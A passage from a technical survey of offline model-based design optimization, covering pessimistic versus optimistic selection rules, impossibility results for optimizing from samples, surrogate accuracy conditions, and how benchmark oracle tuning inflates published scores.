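Finding the worst plausible function for each candidate is also expensive. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, look for cheaper methods in contextual bandits, problems where a program chooses one action for each situation, such as an article for each reader. An earlier method penalizes policies whose estimated value varies a lot, but its objective does not split into separate terms for each record, so ordinary training methods can't easily optimize it. Their alternative adds a penalty for choosing actions that the data collector rarely took:

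β × average over the recorded situations x of Σ_a π(a|x)/μ(a|x).

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in situation x, and μ(a|x) is the probability that the data collector took it. The penalty is 100β for choosing an action that the collector took 1% of the time, and 2β for one taken half the time. A standard classification algorithm can then solve the problem in a single run, but the guarantee is weaker than the earlier method's. The method also requires known values of μ, and few datasets of proteins or superconductors include the probability that each candidate would be tested.

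### Whether any rule can do better

Jin and colleagues proved a version of the 2b(x*) result for decisions made over H steps. The loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take. They call this an oracle property because the method does as well as if it knew in advance which data was relevant.

They also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant times the best policy's margin without the factor β. Their hard case is a choice between two actions with similar success rates and too little data to tell which is better. The two bounds match except for constants and β, which grows with the number of features and steps. They conclude that pessimism is optimal and that the policy it finds is the "best effort" possible with the data.

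Xiao and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They study bandits, where someone has to choose one of k options, called arms, and arm i has n_i noisy measurements. Their family of rules picks the arm with the highest value of

(average measurement) + α/√n_i.

A negative α gives the LCB, zero gives plain maximization, and a positive α gives the upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds the margin and so prefers uncertain arms. Every rule in the family provably has nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss, a property called minimax optimality, as long as the adjustment is no larger than a valid margin. By that standard, a designer who favors uncertain options does as well as one who avoids them.

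The bound for a mis-set multiplier shows why. Its coefficients, κ + κ* and κ* − κ, always add up to 2κ*, so if the best design and the chosen design both have the widest margin, the bound is 2κ* times that margin for any κ between −κ* and κ*. Changing κ only changes how much the bound depends on each design's margin. At κ = κ* the loss is at most 2κ*b(x*), and at κ = −κ*, which is UCB, it is at most 2κ*b(x̂). Online, testing the chosen design would shrink b(x̂), but offline it stays the same.

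The UCB can still outperform the LCB offline when the records cover the bad designs well and the good ones poorly. In simulations with 100 arms, Xiao and colleagues found that the UCB did best when the data collector had rarely tried the near-optimal arms, and the LCB did best when the collector had often tried the best or tenth-best arm.

TF Bind 8 is an extreme example of a task that suits the UCB. The benchmark hides the stronger half of the sequences, so a rule that always chose unseen sequences could not do worse than the best sequence in the training data.

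No rule does nearly as well on every problem as the best rule for that problem. Suppose the true gap between two designs is twice the standard deviation of the measured gap. Plain maximization picks the wrong design 2.3% of the time. A rule that favors design A by one standard deviation is wrong only 0.13% of the time when A is better, but 16% of the time when B is better. A rule that favors B by the same amount has the reverse error rates. No single rule can match both, and Xiao and colleagues prove that the ratio of any single rule's loss to that of the rule with the right bias can grow without limit as data accumulate. This ratio overstates the problem, since all these losses can be tiny with enough data.

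The three designs show the same disagreement in a single decision. Choosing B could lose at most 0.25, if B is worth 0.50 and A is worth 0.75, while choosing A could lose 0.65. Plain maximization thus has the smaller worst-case loss, although the LCB has the better worst-case value. With only two candidates, plain maximization always minimizes the worst-case loss. Choosing A over B can lose at most f̂(B) − f̂(A) + b(A) + b(B), and the margins add the same amount if the choice is reversed, so only the predictions determine which choice has the smaller worst-case loss. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show that maximizing the guaranteed value and minimizing the possible loss are different aims.

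Choosing at random can also reduce the possible loss. Taking B with probability 0.72 and A otherwise limits the expected loss to 0.18. An engineer who can test two designs can eliminate the loss by testing A and B, since C cannot be the best. Testing designs in batches removes much of the conflict between caution and boldness.

### Replies in favor of the LCB

One argument Xiao and colleagues give for pessimism is that the conditions favoring the LCB are more common when there are many arms. To do well, the LCB needs plenty of data on only one good arm, whereas the UCB needs it on every arm worse than some good one. If a random half of ten arms has unlimited data and the rest have one measurement each, the LCB's bound is better than the UCB's in at least 99.6% of cases. With two arms, it is better in at least half. In simulations of actual losses, the share of problems where the LCB performed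 best rose toward 100% as the number of arms grew.

This assumes that whether an arm has data is unrelated to how good it is. Engineers usually test designs they expect to work, which should favor the LCB further. A benchmark that hides the best designs has the opposite effect.

The number of uncertain options also matters. Suppose the three-design example had a fourth design, D, with the same prediction and margin as B. Choosing B could then fall short of the best design by 0.80, if D is worth 1.30 and B is worth 0.50, while choosing A could still fall short by at most 0.65. One promising but uncertain design is a reasonable gamble, but with two or more the designer also has to guess which one is good. A search over protein sequences has an enormous number of promising but uncertain designs.

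In the other argument, Xiao and colleagues use a different standard, dividing each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when told which arm is best. By this measure, the LCB is within a logarithmic factor of optimal on every problem, while plain maximization and the UCB can be arbitrarily worse. Jin and colleagues also divide by the uncertainty about the best policy, so the two papers' theorems do not contradict each other. The two groups disagree about whether this measure should define "optimal".

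The measure partly assumes its conclusion, because it allows a large loss whenever the data contain little information about the best design, which is where the LCB does badly. Xiao and colleagues present the result only as a description of when pessimism helps. Still, the measure suits the designer's situation fairly well. An engineer with good records and one chance to build something benefits more from a rule that reliably exploits those records than from one that does well when they are misleading.

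### Margins for neural surrogates

All the guarantees for the LCB assume that the margin covers the error, but neural surrogates don't come with such a margin. The usual substitute is the disagreement among several networks, multiplied by κ. The theorem applies only if some κ* times the disagreement covers the error everywhere.

No such κ* exists for the ensemble of straight lines, because the lines' shared error grows faster with distance than their disagreement does. If their slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the right multiplier is 5 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 4, and it keeps growing. Networks trained on the same records may have such shared errors too. If the GB1 training data measured something slightly different from binding strength, as the researchers suspected, the networks' disagreement could not have revealed it, because all the networks learned from the same measurements.

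Calibrating the margin on held-out records only partly helps. Suppose an engineer chooses κ so that the margin covers the error for 95% of these records, and the same rate holds across all of TF Bind 8. The margin would still be too small for about 3,300 sequences. Where the surrogate overestimates one of these, the LCB is above the true value, and the search is more likely to choose that sequence. If the chosen design's overestimate exceeds its margin by u, the possible loss grows by u. This is the optimizer's curse again, acting on the lower bound instead of the prediction. The failure rate will probably be higher than 5% far from the data, since held-out records usually lie among the training records.

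Conservative training does not avoid the problem. COMs' proposition limits only the average prediction over the designs the search reaches, so it gives no 2b(x*) guarantee for the design the search returns. Wang and colleagues list COMs among the methods that lack statistical guarantees.

Even where valid margins exist, people often use smaller ones. Wang and colleagues tune β in their method, choosing its value in a later selection step. They follow earlier work that did the same because the theoretical margin may be too loose or depend on unknown quantities. Their selection step can estimate each policy's value from logged data, because the collector took every action with some known probability. An engineer with a fixed set of designs has no such estimate for an untested design. The records alone cannot determine a margin for it either, because an objective can agree with all of them and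 take any value elsewhere.

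## Why a model that predicts well can still design badly

Real objectives have structure that limits the values they can take away from the records, so a model that learns this structure can often predict new designs well. The usual check is to train on some of the records and average the error on the rest. But the held-out records resemble the training records, whereas the search looks for designs that score better than any of them. For some well-structured objectives, a model can predict almost every new record correctly and still be no help in finding a good design.

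Computer scientists describe good prediction as probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability. The learner sees random examples and must return a model with a small average error on new examples from the same distribution. It may fail with small probability, since the examples it sees could be unrepresentative. The number of examples may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, like n² or n³ but not 2^n. A variant called PMAC adds "mostly" and requires all but a small fraction of the predictions to lie within a fixed factor of the truth.

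This definition weights errors by how often a design appears, regardless of how good the design is. A model that is exact for 99.9% of the sequences in TF Bind 8 can be wrong about 65 of them, which could include all the strongest binders. If the examples come from a dataset that leaves out the best designs, errors on those designs do not count at all.

### Learnable and easy to optimize, but not from samples

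In the simplest case, the objective is zero everywhere except at one hidden design. A model that always predicts zero is then almost always right, but nobody can find the design without checking them all. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) asked the harder question of whether random samples are enough to optimize objectives that are learnable and would be easy to optimize with free access to their values.

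In this setting, a design is a set S of at most k items out of n. The algorithm receives polynomially many random sets with their values f(S) and, with unlimited computing time, has to return a set worth at least a constant fraction of the best one. A class of functions counts as optimizable from samples if this is possible for even one sampling distribution, so an impossibility result covers every distribution, including the most informative.

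The main example is maximum coverage. Suppose a phone company can build masts on k of n possible sites, and f(S) is the number of households in range of at least one mast when the masts are on the sites in S. If the company can evaluate f on any set of sites, a greedy search that repeatedly adds the site covering the most new households reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. Coverage functions are also PMAC-learnable under every distribution, to any constant accuracy short of perfect.

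Even so, Balkanski and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best coverage from polynomially many samples. The guarantee can be no better than about n^(−1/5) if the number of households can be exponential in n. If that number is polynomial in n, the limit is 2^(−Ω(√(log n))), where Ω hides a constant factor. Both limits shrink to zero as n grows. (*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* quotes the second limit with √n in place of √(log n). This cannot be right, because k sites chosen at random achieve at least k/n of the best coverage on average, which is far more when n is large.)

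Two later papers found the same gap in minimization problems. In *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, Balkanski and Singer (2017) constructed a family of submodular functions with values between 0 and 1. Submodular functions have diminishing returns: adding an item to a set never increases the value by more than adding it to one of that set's subsets. The family is PAC-learnable, and an algorithm with full access to the function can minimize it in polynomial time. But no algorithm given only polynomially many samples can guarantee a value closer than about 1/2 to the minimum, and a trivial algorithm already guarantees 1/2.

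The result for convex functions is more surprising, because every downhill path on them leads toward the minimum. Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, proved that a non-trivial approximation can require exponentially many samples in the number of variables, even for a class that is PAC-learnable from a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of variables. They also proved strong lower bounds for convex functions that change at a limited rate and for those that curve upward everywhere.

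### How the samples hide the answer

All three proofs rely on a hidden partition. A simplified version of the coverage proof has ten groups of 100 sites and a budget of 100 masts. In the one good group, every site covers a different village. In each of the other nine, all 100 sites cover the same village. Building on every site in the good group covers 100 villages, while building on every site in any other group covers one.

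Suppose each recorded plan contains at most one site from any group. A plan's value is then the number of groups it uses, whichever group is good. A surrogate that has learned this rule predicts the value of every such plan perfectly, but even a designer who knows the ten groups cannot tell from these plans which one is good. Building on one group at random covers 10.9 villages on average. The designer's best option, building ten masts in each group, covers 19 villages, less than a fifth of the optimum.

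Larger plans would reveal which sites are in the good group, because their value would keep rising as they included more of those sites. The proof prevents this by adding many "masking" sites, each of which covers a scattered subset of all the villages. A large random plan contains enough masking sites to cover every village by themselves, so all large plans have the same value. But masking sites help the designer little, because a budget of k of them covers only a small share of the villages.

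The simplified version has a gap, because among enough small plans, a few will contain two sites from the same group. Balkanski and colleagues close it by constructing good and bad groups whose values are the same until a plan takes more than about log log n sites from a group, which random plans almost never do. This construction is the difficult part of the proof. They also show that the impossibility holds even if the algorithm is told which households each site covers and is missing only the households' weights, such as the number of people in each.

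Ten new measurements, one for each group, would solve the simplified problem. The difficulty therefore comes from the fixed sample, and more accurate prediction on plans like the recorded ones does not reduce it.

### What the impossibility results leave open

These theorems compare the chosen design with the best possible one. They don't rule out a modest improvement on the best recorded design, which the designer can always match by returning it. They also concern the hardest members of each class as n grows. A limit that is exponential in the number of variables doesn't show whether designing a robot with 60 dimensions is feasible, because the rate of growth matters. Over 60 variables, the number of samples needed would grow about 300-fold if each variable added 10%, but about 10^18-fold if each variable doubled it.

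Some functions are easy to optimize from samples. If the value of a set is the sum of its items' values, and each sample includes each item independently at random, the designer can estimate an item's contribution by subtracting the average value of the samples without it from the average value of the samples with it. Choosing the k items with the highest estimates then gives a set with almost the highest possible value for its size. The same kind of structure made it possible to combine the best parts of different records.

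The guarantee weakens as the items interact more. Balkanski and colleagues measure the interaction with the curvature c, the largest share of its stand-alone value that an item can lose when other items are present. The best possible guarantee from independent samples is (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²), which is 0.69 for c = 0.2, 0.40 for c = 0.5, and zero for c = 1.

Richer measurements can also help. In *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020), each sample records which elements a set covers as well as how many, which makes a constant-factor guarantee possible for some sampling distributions but not all.

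Balkanski and colleagues also asked how accurate a surrogate has to be. They call a function recoverable if a learner can predict it everywhere to within a factor of 1 ± 1/n². If the function is also monotone and submodular (extra items never reduce its value, and each adds less as the set grows), greedy search on a surrogate this accurate gets about 63% of the best value. Accuracy to within a small constant factor is not enough, because a slightly wrong surrogate can lose the diminishing returns that make greedy search work. The surrogate's maximum would still be a good design, but there may be no efficient way to find it.

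Some functions can be optimized from samples even though they can't be recovered from them. If the value of a set is the value of its single best item, the designer may learn nothing about the poor items from the samples, because a better one is usually present. Optimization still succeeds because the designer doesn't need to know about the poor items. Two papers from 2026 try to specify where a surrogate needs to be accurate.

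### Accuracy along the search path

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* proposes algorithm-dependent learnability, which requires accuracy only at the designs that a particular search algorithm evaluates. With high probability over the samples, the surrogate must satisfy

(1 − β) f(x) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ (1 + β) f(x)

at every design x that the algorithm evaluates while running on f̂. This includes designs that it considers and rejects. A greedy choice of 10 items from 100 evaluates 955 sets, out of about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, so the condition is far weaker than accuracy everywhere.

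The paper proves that this is enough for greedy search on monotone submodular objectives with a limit of k items. With q = (1 − β)/(1 + β), the search gets at least this share of the best value:

[(q/k) / (1 − q(1 − 1/k))] · [1 − q^k (1 − 1/k)^k].

| Error along the path, β | Guarantee for k = 10 | Guarantee for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
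| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Errors compound with the number of choices, k. An error of 1% barely weakens the guarantee over ten choices but halves it over 100, so a useful guarantee needs the error β to be well below 1/k. The theorem also covers objectives with only roughly diminishing returns, but with a weaker guarantee.

The second guarantee is for local search, which adds or removes one item at a time as long as each change raises the predicted value appreciably. It applies to submodular objectives that extra items can reduce, with no limit on the number of items. An example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Local search is guaranteed about a third of the best value with an exact surrogate, but only 0.14 of it with 100 items and β = 0.01.

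For gradient methods, the condition concerns slopes. The surrogate's gradient must be within ζ of the true gradient wherever the algorithm computes it. The paper considers the minimization of a convex function over a region of diameter D, where the true gradient has length at most G. After T steps of gradient descent with a suitable step size, the average of the designs visited is worse than the best design in the region by at most

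(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

More steps shrink the first term but not the second. With G = D = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.11 after 10,000. The bound keeps improving with more steps only because it assumes that the gradient stays accurate along the whole path. A longer real search may enter regions where ζ is much larger.

If the designer knew how the error grows, the theorem could help set a limit on how far to search. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient error at x is x. If the search can go no farther than R, both ζ and D are at most R, and a long search loses at most R² relative to the best design within the limit. That design is (1 − R)²/2 worse than the optimum at x = 1. The total, R² + (1 − R)²/2, is lowest at R = 1/3, which is more cautious than the best limit, R = 1, but much better than no limit.

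The designer can't check the condition from the data. After training, they can list every design the search would evaluate, which shows where the model must be accurate, but checking its accuracy there requires the true scores of those designs. The margins in the LCB theorem have the same problem. The paper describes the link between its theory and practical methods as "motivational rather than a formal implication". Its own method strings records together into artificial improving paths, meant to resemble the paths of a real search, and trains on those.

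Better training can't always satisfy the condition either. If a learner could satisfy it for every coverage function with a small enough β, greedy search would get a constant fraction of the best coverage, which Balkanski and colleagues proved impossible. In the mast example, greedy search soon considers plans with several sites from the same group. The surrogate predicts these plans poorly because the samples contain none of them.

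### Ranking good designs above bad ones

A search that only compares values needs the surrogate to rank the designs along its path correctly, but not to predict their values accurately. For example, a surrogate that predicted ten times the true value of every design would fail the condition for any β below 1, but greedy search would make the same choices with it as with the true values.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build their theory on order. They call a design near-optimal if its true value is within ε of the best. Their ranking error is the probability that the surrogate ranks a randomly chosen near-optimal design no higher than a randomly chosen worse one. They assume that the loss for each pair of designs lies between 0 and 1. With high probability, the ranking error is then at most the sum of

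- the ranking error on pairs of training records;
- a term for the complexity of the family of surrogates;
- 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), for m records and a failure probability of δ;
- a shift term Δ, the largest difference that any surrogate in the family could show between its ranking error on the training pairs and on the pairs that matter.

The first three terms are familiar from ordinary learning theory and shrink with good training and more data. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the third is about 0.04. The shift term does not shrink with more records of the same kind. Lyu and colleagues also assume that a smoothed version of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. This lets them bound the shift by L times a sum of distances, mainly the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the data.

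The one-dimensional example shows how large the shift can be. Suppose designs range from 0 to 4 and the records lie between 0 and 0.1. A design is near-optimal if its value is within 0.02 of the best, which means x is between 0.8 and 1.2. The surrogate f̂(x) = x ranks all the records correctly, but it ranks every design with x > 1.2 above the near-optimal ones, so its ranking error is 78% if all designs are equally likely. Training on order instead of values would not help here, because the surrogate already orders the records correctly.

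Lyu and colleagues claim that ranking has provably tighter guarantees than regression. Their regression bound has no term for distribution shift because its proof assumes that half the records are drawn from near-optimal designs and half from worse ones. Offline datasets aren't sampled this way. The comparison is therefore between a bound that accounts for shift and one that assumes there is none, so it doesn't establish which method is less affected by shift. The regression bound also requires a minimum gap in value between near-optimal and worse designs, which a continuous objective generally doesn't have.

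Their experiments give better support for ranking. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for a two-variable test function with three peaks. Regression flattened the peaks and missed at least one, while their method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR), recovered all three. DAR mostly trains on pairs with one record from the best 20% and one from the rest. Narrowing the top group to the best 5% lowered the scores on all five Design-Bench tasks they used. On the three-peaked function, every surrogate they tested ranked designs less accurately farther from the data.

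A surrogate with a low ranking error can still lead to a bad design, because the error is an average over pairs of sequences, while the search returns only the top of the ranking. Suppose that the near-optimal designs in TF Bind 8 are the best 1%, or 655 sequences, and the surrogate is perfect except that it ranks one useless sequence first. Its ranking error is about 0.0015%, but a search for the highest prediction returns the useless sequence. With 128 useless sequences at the top, the error is still only 0.2%, but a batch of the top 128 contains no useful design. A surrogate that ranks the best sequence first and orders the rest at random has an error of nearly 50%, yet the search finds the optimum.

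Designers cannot check the bound either. They can compute the training error, but the shift term depends on where the near-optimal designs are, which they are still trying to find. The distance form of the bound also includes the diameter of the dataset. With 60 standardized variables that vary independently, two typical records are about 11 units apart, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless unless L is below about 0.09.

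The bound does not determine how far to search, because it contains no step count or penalty strength. It describes how far away the good designs are, which is a property of the problem. DAR limits its search by reusing the step size and number of steps from earlier regression methods, which it can do because it standardizes the surrogate's output. Lyu and colleagues interpret the distance term as an intrinsic limit on all offline methods, but a large upper bound on the error does not prove that the error is large. For example, a surrogate that has learned an additive objective can rank distant designs correctly. Proving that no method can succeed requires an argument like the hidden partition.

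### What a low validation error permits

Both 2026 conditions concern designs outside the records, so average error on held-out records measures neither. Suppose the true objective is x − cx²/2, the surrogate is f̂(x) = x, and the records lie within 0.1 of zero, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1. The table compares three values of c.

| Curvature c | Typical held-out error | Best distance to move | True value at distance 1 | True value at distance 10 |
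|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 10 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.5 | −40 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.1 | −4 | −490 |

The held-out errors are almost identical, but the best distances differ by a factor of 100. Distinguishing the first two cases by average error would take more than 30 million held-out records. A designer who saw an error close to the noise level and loosened the penalty to reach a distance of 10 would do well in the first case and very badly in the others.

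A low validation error therefore does not justify lowering α or κ, raising τ or taking more steps. An improvement in validation error does not justify these changes either if it comes from a larger network or from more records in the same region. Records from farther out can justify them, because they test the surrogate where the search might go.

A low validation error does justify choosing among new designs of the same kind as the records. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* describes a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that makes this precise. They replaced the goal of finding the best design anywhere with finding the best in a random sample of designs, and proved that a class of functions is optimizable in this weaker sense exactly when it is PMAC-learnable. A laboratory that generates a thousand variants by its usual process can reasonably use an accurate surrogate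 to pick which to test. Gradient ascent on the same surrogate produces designs that the usual process would almost never generate, so the validation error does not apply to them.

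## Choosing the settings without testing any design

An engineer who cannot rely on held-out error needs another basis for choosing α, τ, κ or the number of steps, and the records may not provide one.

### Two objectives that fit the same records

Suppose all the records lie within 0.1 of zero, and the true objective is either x − x²/2 or the less curved x − x²/8. The two differ by at most 0.00375 over that range. The surrogate f̂(x) = x fits both, so a search with penalty strength λ ends at x = 1/λ in either case.

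| Penalty strength λ | Chosen design | True value if the objective bends sharply | True value if it bends gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

The best penalty strength is 1 for the sharp objective and 1/4 for the gentle one. If the sharp objective is the true one, using 1/4 gives −4 instead of 0.5. If the gentle objective is the true one, using 1 gives 0.875 instead of 2.

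More records of the same kind would settle the question very slowly. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single measurement at x = 1 is enough to identify the right objective about 97% of the time, because the two objectives differ there by 0.375. At x = 0.1, it would take 10,000 measurements to reach the same accuracy, even if the engineer already knows that the objective is one of the two.

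The choice therefore needs an assumption from outside the records, such as a limit on how sharply the objective can bend, which might come from physics or earlier projects on similar designs. If the engineer knows only that one of the two objectives is true, the best λ still depends on the aim. Setting λ = 1 guarantees a value of at least 0.5, the highest guarantee possible. Setting λ = 1/2 limits the loss to 0.5 whichever objective is true, the smallest limit possible. If the engineer thinks the two objectives are equally likely, λ = 5/8, the average of the two ideal strengths, gives the highest average value, 0.8.

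### Design-Bench's ban on tuning with the oracle

In Design-Bench, Trabucco and colleagues forbid querying the oracle, even to tune hyperparameters, the settings (such as λ) that an engineer fixes before running an algorithm. They require the settings to be independent of the final score given the dataset. This means that the oracle's scores should give someone who already has the dataset no further clue about which settings the designer chose. A grid search that keeps the value of λ the oracle scores highest breaks this rule, though it would be the quickest way to choose λ on a benchmark. Choosing the value with the lowest validation loss is allowed.

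Their appendix gives tuning advice for each method in the benchmark.

| Method | Advice for tuning without the oracle |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Train the surrogate to its lowest validation loss. Use a step size small enough that each step raises the prediction. Fix the number of steps. |
| COMs | Set α or τ by validation performance. Fix the number of steps at 50. |
| CbAS | Check the surrogate and the generative model on held-out records. Use the weakest regularization at which the generative model does not collapse. |
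| Autofocused CbAS, which retrains the surrogate as the search moves | As for CbAS, and check that the surrogate's validation rank correlation stays above a threshold such as 0.9. |
| Model inversion networks (MINs), which generate a design for a requested score | Check that the generated designs change when the requested score changes. |
| REINFORCE, which adjusts a distribution over designs | Keep surrogates with a low enough validation loss. Check that updates raise the predicted score. |
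| CMA-ES | Train the surrogate as above and use the software's default settings. |

Nearly all of these checks test whether a model fits data like the records, or whether the search raises the prediction. Neither kind can reveal that a search has gone too far. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge this gap for gradient ascent, where they used a fixed number of steps and left an offline criterion to "future work". In their conclusion, they also leave the problem of how to select models and hyperparameters to later research, and suggest evaluating the proposed designs offline as one promising approach.

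The advice for COMs, to set the parameter "as high as possible, permitting high validation performance", comes closest to a rule for the amount of conservatism. However, it does not distinguish α from τ, and raising α adds conservatism while raising τ reduces it. The rule is reasonable for α, since it adds as much conservatism as possible while the surrogate still fits the records. Applied to τ, it would remove the conservatism altogether, because a looser constraint generally lets the surrogate fit better.

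Even for α, the rule would make the same choice for both objectives, because their validation losses are almost the same. But in the earlier COMs example, the best α for the sharp objective was about 0.0086. For the gentle one it is practically zero, because an unpenalized search of 50 steps happens to end near x = 4.

### How oracle scores leak into published results

Tuning on the oracle inflates a published score in two ways. One is the optimizer's curse, applied to settings. In the Design-Bench results for the Ant robot, the scores of autofocused CbAS had a standard deviation of 0.045 between runs, so an average over eight runs has a standard error of about 0.016. If someone tried 20 equally good settings and reported the best average, the result would be about 0.03 too high, while the gap between CbAS and its autofocused version on that task is only 0.006.

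Rerunning the winning setting with new random seeds would remove this inflation, but not the other kind. Suppose a benchmark consists of one task with the sharp objective and one with the gentle objective. A researcher who uses the oracle to pick the best λ for each task reports scores of 0.5 and 2, an average of 1.25. A researcher who uses λ = 1 for both reports an average of 0.69. Both use the same method, and the whole difference comes from information about the true objectives that an engineer with a new problem wouldn't have. This leakage favors methods whose results depend strongly on their settings, because they gain the most from a well-chosen one.

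Leakage can also occur without a grid search, such as when a researcher tries a few defaults, looks at the benchmark scores, and applies the best default to every task in the same benchmark. For example, the number of steps that ARCOO uses to find risky designs came from comparing true scores on Hopper, one of the six test tasks. One default shared by many tasks leaks much less than a separate setting for each, but the reported scores are still not entirely offline. It would be cleaner to choose the default on some tasks and report scores only on the others.

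Readers often can't tell which of these happened. Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022) note in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* that papers use validation sets in different ways and sometimes do not explain how they split the data. For example, the paper that introduced MINs mentions no validation set.

Their own experiments show how easily hidden information gets in. On every task except Hopper, they took their validation designs from the part of the dataset that Design-Bench hides from algorithms. Hopper has no hidden part, so they held out the better half of its training set. For their final results, they chose the most promising validation metric for each task by its correlation with the true scores. They disclose the extra data and say it makes direct comparison with other Design-Bench results difficult.

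### Validating on the best or most extreme records

Beckham and colleagues looked for a validation metric that engineers could trust without an oracle. They trained on low-scoring designs and validated on higher-scoring ones. This tests whether a method can move from worse designs to better ones, as the real search must.

They tested diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into designs and can aim for a requested score. The main setting is the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the model pursues that score. Like the penalty strength, it can be too high or too low. With too much guidance, the designs become too alike and may be bad despite seeming to score well. With too little, the model misses some of the high-scoring designs.

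For each combination of settings, the researchers computed five metrics. Four of them use a validation model, a network trained on both the low-scoring and the high-scoring records.

- *Agreement* is the squared difference between the score requested from the diffusion model and the score that the validation model predicts for the resulting design.
- *Fréchet distance* measures how far the generated designs are, as a group, from the held-out high scorers.
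- *Predicted reward* is the validation model's average prediction for the best 128 generated designs.
- *Density and coverage* measure how well the generated designs match the held-out ones and how many kinds of held-out design they include.
- *Denoising loss* is the diffusion model's training loss computed on the held-out designs, which needs no validation model.

They then scored designs from each trained model with the benchmark's oracle and calculated how well each metric correlated with the true result. They made seven comparisons on Ant, D'Kitty, Superconductor and the lower-scoring half of Hopper, four with one version of the diffusion model and three with another. Agreement had the best correlation in three comparisons, Fréchet distance in two, and predicted reward and denoising loss in one each.

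Three wins in seven comparisons is weak evidence for preferring agreement. A metric can also correlate well by separating failed settings from acceptable ones, without identifying the best of the acceptable ones. On Ant, D'Kitty and Superconductor, the chosen models produced designs that beat the best training record, some by a wide margin. On Hopper, the best design scored 0.143, compared with 0.272 for the best training record. Hopper has 5,126 variables and this version had only 1,600 training designs, so Beckham and colleagues suspect that the validation model was too poor for most of the metrics to work. They also warn that the ranking might not hold for other kinds of generative model or for discrete designs.

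An engineer without access to hidden data would have to hold out some of the best records instead, so the surrogate would train without the most useful examples. The engineer could retrain on all the records after choosing the settings, but the new surrogate may need different settings. The method also assumes that the surrogate will be about as reliable beyond the best records as it was when extrapolating from low scorers to high scorers. In the two-objective example, training on records up to x = 0.05 and validating on the rest would test a move of 0.05, but λ has to be chosen for moves of 1 to 4.

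Engineers can also hold out records by position instead of by score. *WingBench* reports such a test on models that predict whether a wing design will fail in the simulator. The data were 4,544 designs with 38 variables each. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random failed design a higher risk than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With ordinary cross-validation, three kinds of model had AUCs of 0.69, 0.65 and 0.71. Training on the central 85% of designs and testing on the extreme 15% lowered these to 0.62, 0.52 and 0.63. The second model, which predicts from the 15 most similar designs, was then barely better than guessing. An engineer can run this test using only the existing records, and a large drop is a good reason to keep the search close to them. A small drop is weaker evidence for searching farther out, because the search may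 go beyond the most extreme record.

### Testing a menu of settings with error control

*Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) presents a more formal approach. The engineer lists candidate settings, such as ten penalty strengths, and defines success, for example as at least 10% of the designs beating the natural protein. The method returns the settings that pass a statistical test of success. If 10% of a setting's designs beat the natural protein, a batch of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one that does.

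The test starts with the surrogate's predictions for N designs generated under a setting, and then corrects them with n labeled records that the surrogate did not train on. If success means a high enough average score, the estimate of that average is

(1/N) Σ f̂(x_i) + (1/n) Σ w_j (y_j − f̂(x_j)),

where the first sum runs over the new designs and the second over the held-out records. The weight w_j is the density ratio: how likely the setting is to generate the design x_j, divided by how likely that design was to appear in the records. Errors on records that resemble the new designs therefore count most.

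Suppose the surrogate predicts an average of 1.2 for the new designs and the weighted errors average −0.3, so the corrected estimate is 0.9. If success requires an average of 0.7 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.05, it is four standard errors above the requirement. An unsuccessful setting would produce such a result by chance less than once in 30,000 tries.

Each setting tested adds another chance of a false success, so the method divides the allowed error rate by the number of settings. With 100 settings and an overall error rate of 10%, each must pass at the 0.1% level, or about 3.1 standard errors. With ten settings, about 2.3 would be enough, so adding settings raises the threshold fairly little.

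Fannjiang and Park prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every setting the method returns is successful, where α is the allowed error rate (not the weight in COMs). The engineer can use any of the returned settings, including the least cautious. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing. This may mean that none is successful, or that the data are insufficient to identify one that is.

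The method also gives a way to judge when a setting's designs are too far from the data, because the standard error grows as they move away from the records. A few held-out records then receive very large weights and the rest hardly count. If records and designs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the designs' average is shifted by m standard deviations, then n held-out records are about as informative as n/e^(m²) records from the design distribution.

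| Shift of the designs, in standard deviations | What 5,000 held-out records are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1,839 |
| 2 | 92 |
| 3 | less than 1 |

Small shifts in many variables add up. Moving each of 60 independent variables by half a standard deviation is a total shift of 3.9 standard deviations, which would reduce the effective sample size of 5,000 records to far below one. The test is therefore much better suited to problems like Fannjiang and Park's protein task, which varies four positions in GB1, giving 160,000 possible designs, than to Design-Bench's robot tasks.

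The guarantee requires known density ratios. Laboratories often make protein variants by choosing each amino acid at random with set probabilities, which gives both densities simple formulas. Designs from a gradient search have no such formula for their density. Fannjiang and Park estimate unknown ratios with a classifier, but the theorem does not cover estimated ratios.

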